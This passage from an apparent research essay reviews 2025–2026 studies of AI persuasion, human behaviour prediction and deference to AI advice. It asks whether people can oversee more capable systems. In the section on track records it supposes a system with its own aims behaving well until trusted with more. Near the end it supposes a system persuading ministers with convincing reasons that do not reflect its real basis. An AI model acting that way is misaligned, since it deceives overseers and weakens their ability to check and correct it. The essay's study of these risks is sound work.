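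In *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), language models simulated classrooms of pupils answering 631 maths questions. Gemma models, which were weaker at maths, predicted real pupils' results better than stronger models did. Mathematical ability doesn't fully explain the difference. A Llama model and a Gemma model solved 81% and 83% of the questions themselves, but their predictions correlated with real eighth-grade pupils' results at 0.44 and 0.72 respectively.

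*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) suggests that a model's usefulness for predicting which questions people find hard may peak at a middling level of ability. A model that answers nearly everything correctly gives few clues about which questions are hard, while a very weak model makes errors that don't resemble people's. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found a similar decline among the most capable models. Between o3 and GPT-5, models' judgements of games moved closer to game theory and further from people's.

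*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) suggests that people depart from the ideal answer partly because they can do only so much calculation in their heads, while a model that has read the textbook solution can recall it without running into that limit.

If this pattern holds for much more capable systems, they could be good at predicting which message people will like but poor at predicting which step of an explanation people will fail to follow. Persuasion depends mostly on the first skill, while teaching people enough to check a system's work depends more on the second.

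Developers can also train a model specifically to predict people. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. Chiron predicted individuals' answers with an average accuracy of 50%, compared with 39–42% for leading general models. It was also much better at estimating the size of experimental effects, which general models exaggerate because the people they simulate are too alike. Suppose a message raises ratings by 2 points. If real people's ratings have a standard deviation of 10, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, but if the simulated people's ratings have a standard deviation of only 1, the effect looks like 2 standard deviations.

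A curse of knowledge in general models is therefore weak protection against a system whose developers want it to understand people, although even Chiron was wrong about individuals half the time.

### Persuading without understanding the listener

A persuader may not need an accurate picture of the listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals, and the listener doesn't know four of them. Revealing two specific facts wins the game, but revealing everything leads a rational listener to choose a different proposal. In one version the persuader can see what the listener knows and wants, and in the other it has to ask.

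| Listener | Listener's views | Success of OpenAI's o3 | Success of human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned views | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned views | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own views | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When the bot's views were hidden, o3 asked too few questions and revealed too much information. The same approach worked on people. In the two conditions where human listeners' views were hidden, o3's leads over human persuaders could be due to chance, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. Still, o3 was at least competitive with human persuaders, even though it hardly asked listeners what they wanted.

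o3 did not necessarily trick people. In the games with assigned views, their choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and some were better. They volunteered information and were willing to accept the persuader's proposal when it left them no worse off.

The conditions in which views were shown may be closer to how people will use AI systems, because an assistant that has answered someone's questions for years would already have a lot of information about what they believe and want.

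### Following a system for its results

People can also follow a system because its advice has worked before. *Levels of superpersuasion* describes this as an especially strong route to influence, because a system that ran a company or a government very well could gain power without being good at persuasion. Suppose an AI system has handled a retailer's purchasing for three years and cut its costs every year. The directors may approve its next order without reading the reasons, and if they read the reasons and don't understand them, they may no longer see that as grounds for refusal.

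A track record is one of Goldman's better signs of expertise, but it covers only the kinds of work whose results people can see. The directors can infer little from three years of good purchasing about the quality of the system's advice on a merger that will take ten years to judge. A system with aims of its own could also behave well until the directors trusted it with something more important.

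People sometimes defer to advisers that lack a good track record. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer questions. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated their willingness to decline, even though the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned no reward, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right.

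In an invented example, people without advice answer 60 questions out of 100 and get 40 right, while people with advice answer 95 and get 30 right. The advice has done more harm than filling gaps with bad guesses would, because people have lost at least ten correct answers they would otherwise have given. Paying people for accuracy made them override the AI more often and partly restored their willingness to withhold judgement, so they had some ability to judge for themselves but needed a reason to use it.

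People may respond differently to a machine's orders than to its advice. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) cites research by Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, who found that employees followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This gives some support to the argument from distrust. But employees can often recognise an unethical instruction without special expertise, so the result is weak evidence about how they would treat orders that are merely hard to understand.

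Leading a team also takes more than knowing the answers. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) again used random assignment to measure how much human leaders improve their teams' results. Successful leaders scored higher on social and fluid intelligence, asked more questions and took turns more in conversation. A system that talks a lot and asks little, as o3 did, might win an argument with a team and still lead it badly.

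### Who can close the gap

A more capable party can often choose to be easier to understand, which removes much of the penalty for being far ahead in Simonton's formula. The less capable party has no equivalent choice, since someone who decides to understand a thousand-page proof may still be unable to. Study helps only if they have the time and the ability to learn what they are missing.

Some ideas remain hard to understand even when the speaker is willing to simplify them, but this limits oversight much more than influence. The system can persuade the ministers to close the port without explaining 4,000 forecasts. It can tell them that closing it will save £200 million, or that voters will blame them if they keep it open. But to check the advice, the ministers need to know how the conclusion depends on the forecasts, and a simple reason that the system chose because it was convincing may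 have little to do with that.

The weaker party can still refuse to act on anything it can't test, limit how much the system may say and to whom, or ask another AI system to examine the system's reasons. Refusal requires no understanding, but it means giving up good advice that can't be tested. If people ask another system, they must then decide whether to trust that one, as in a chain of overseers.
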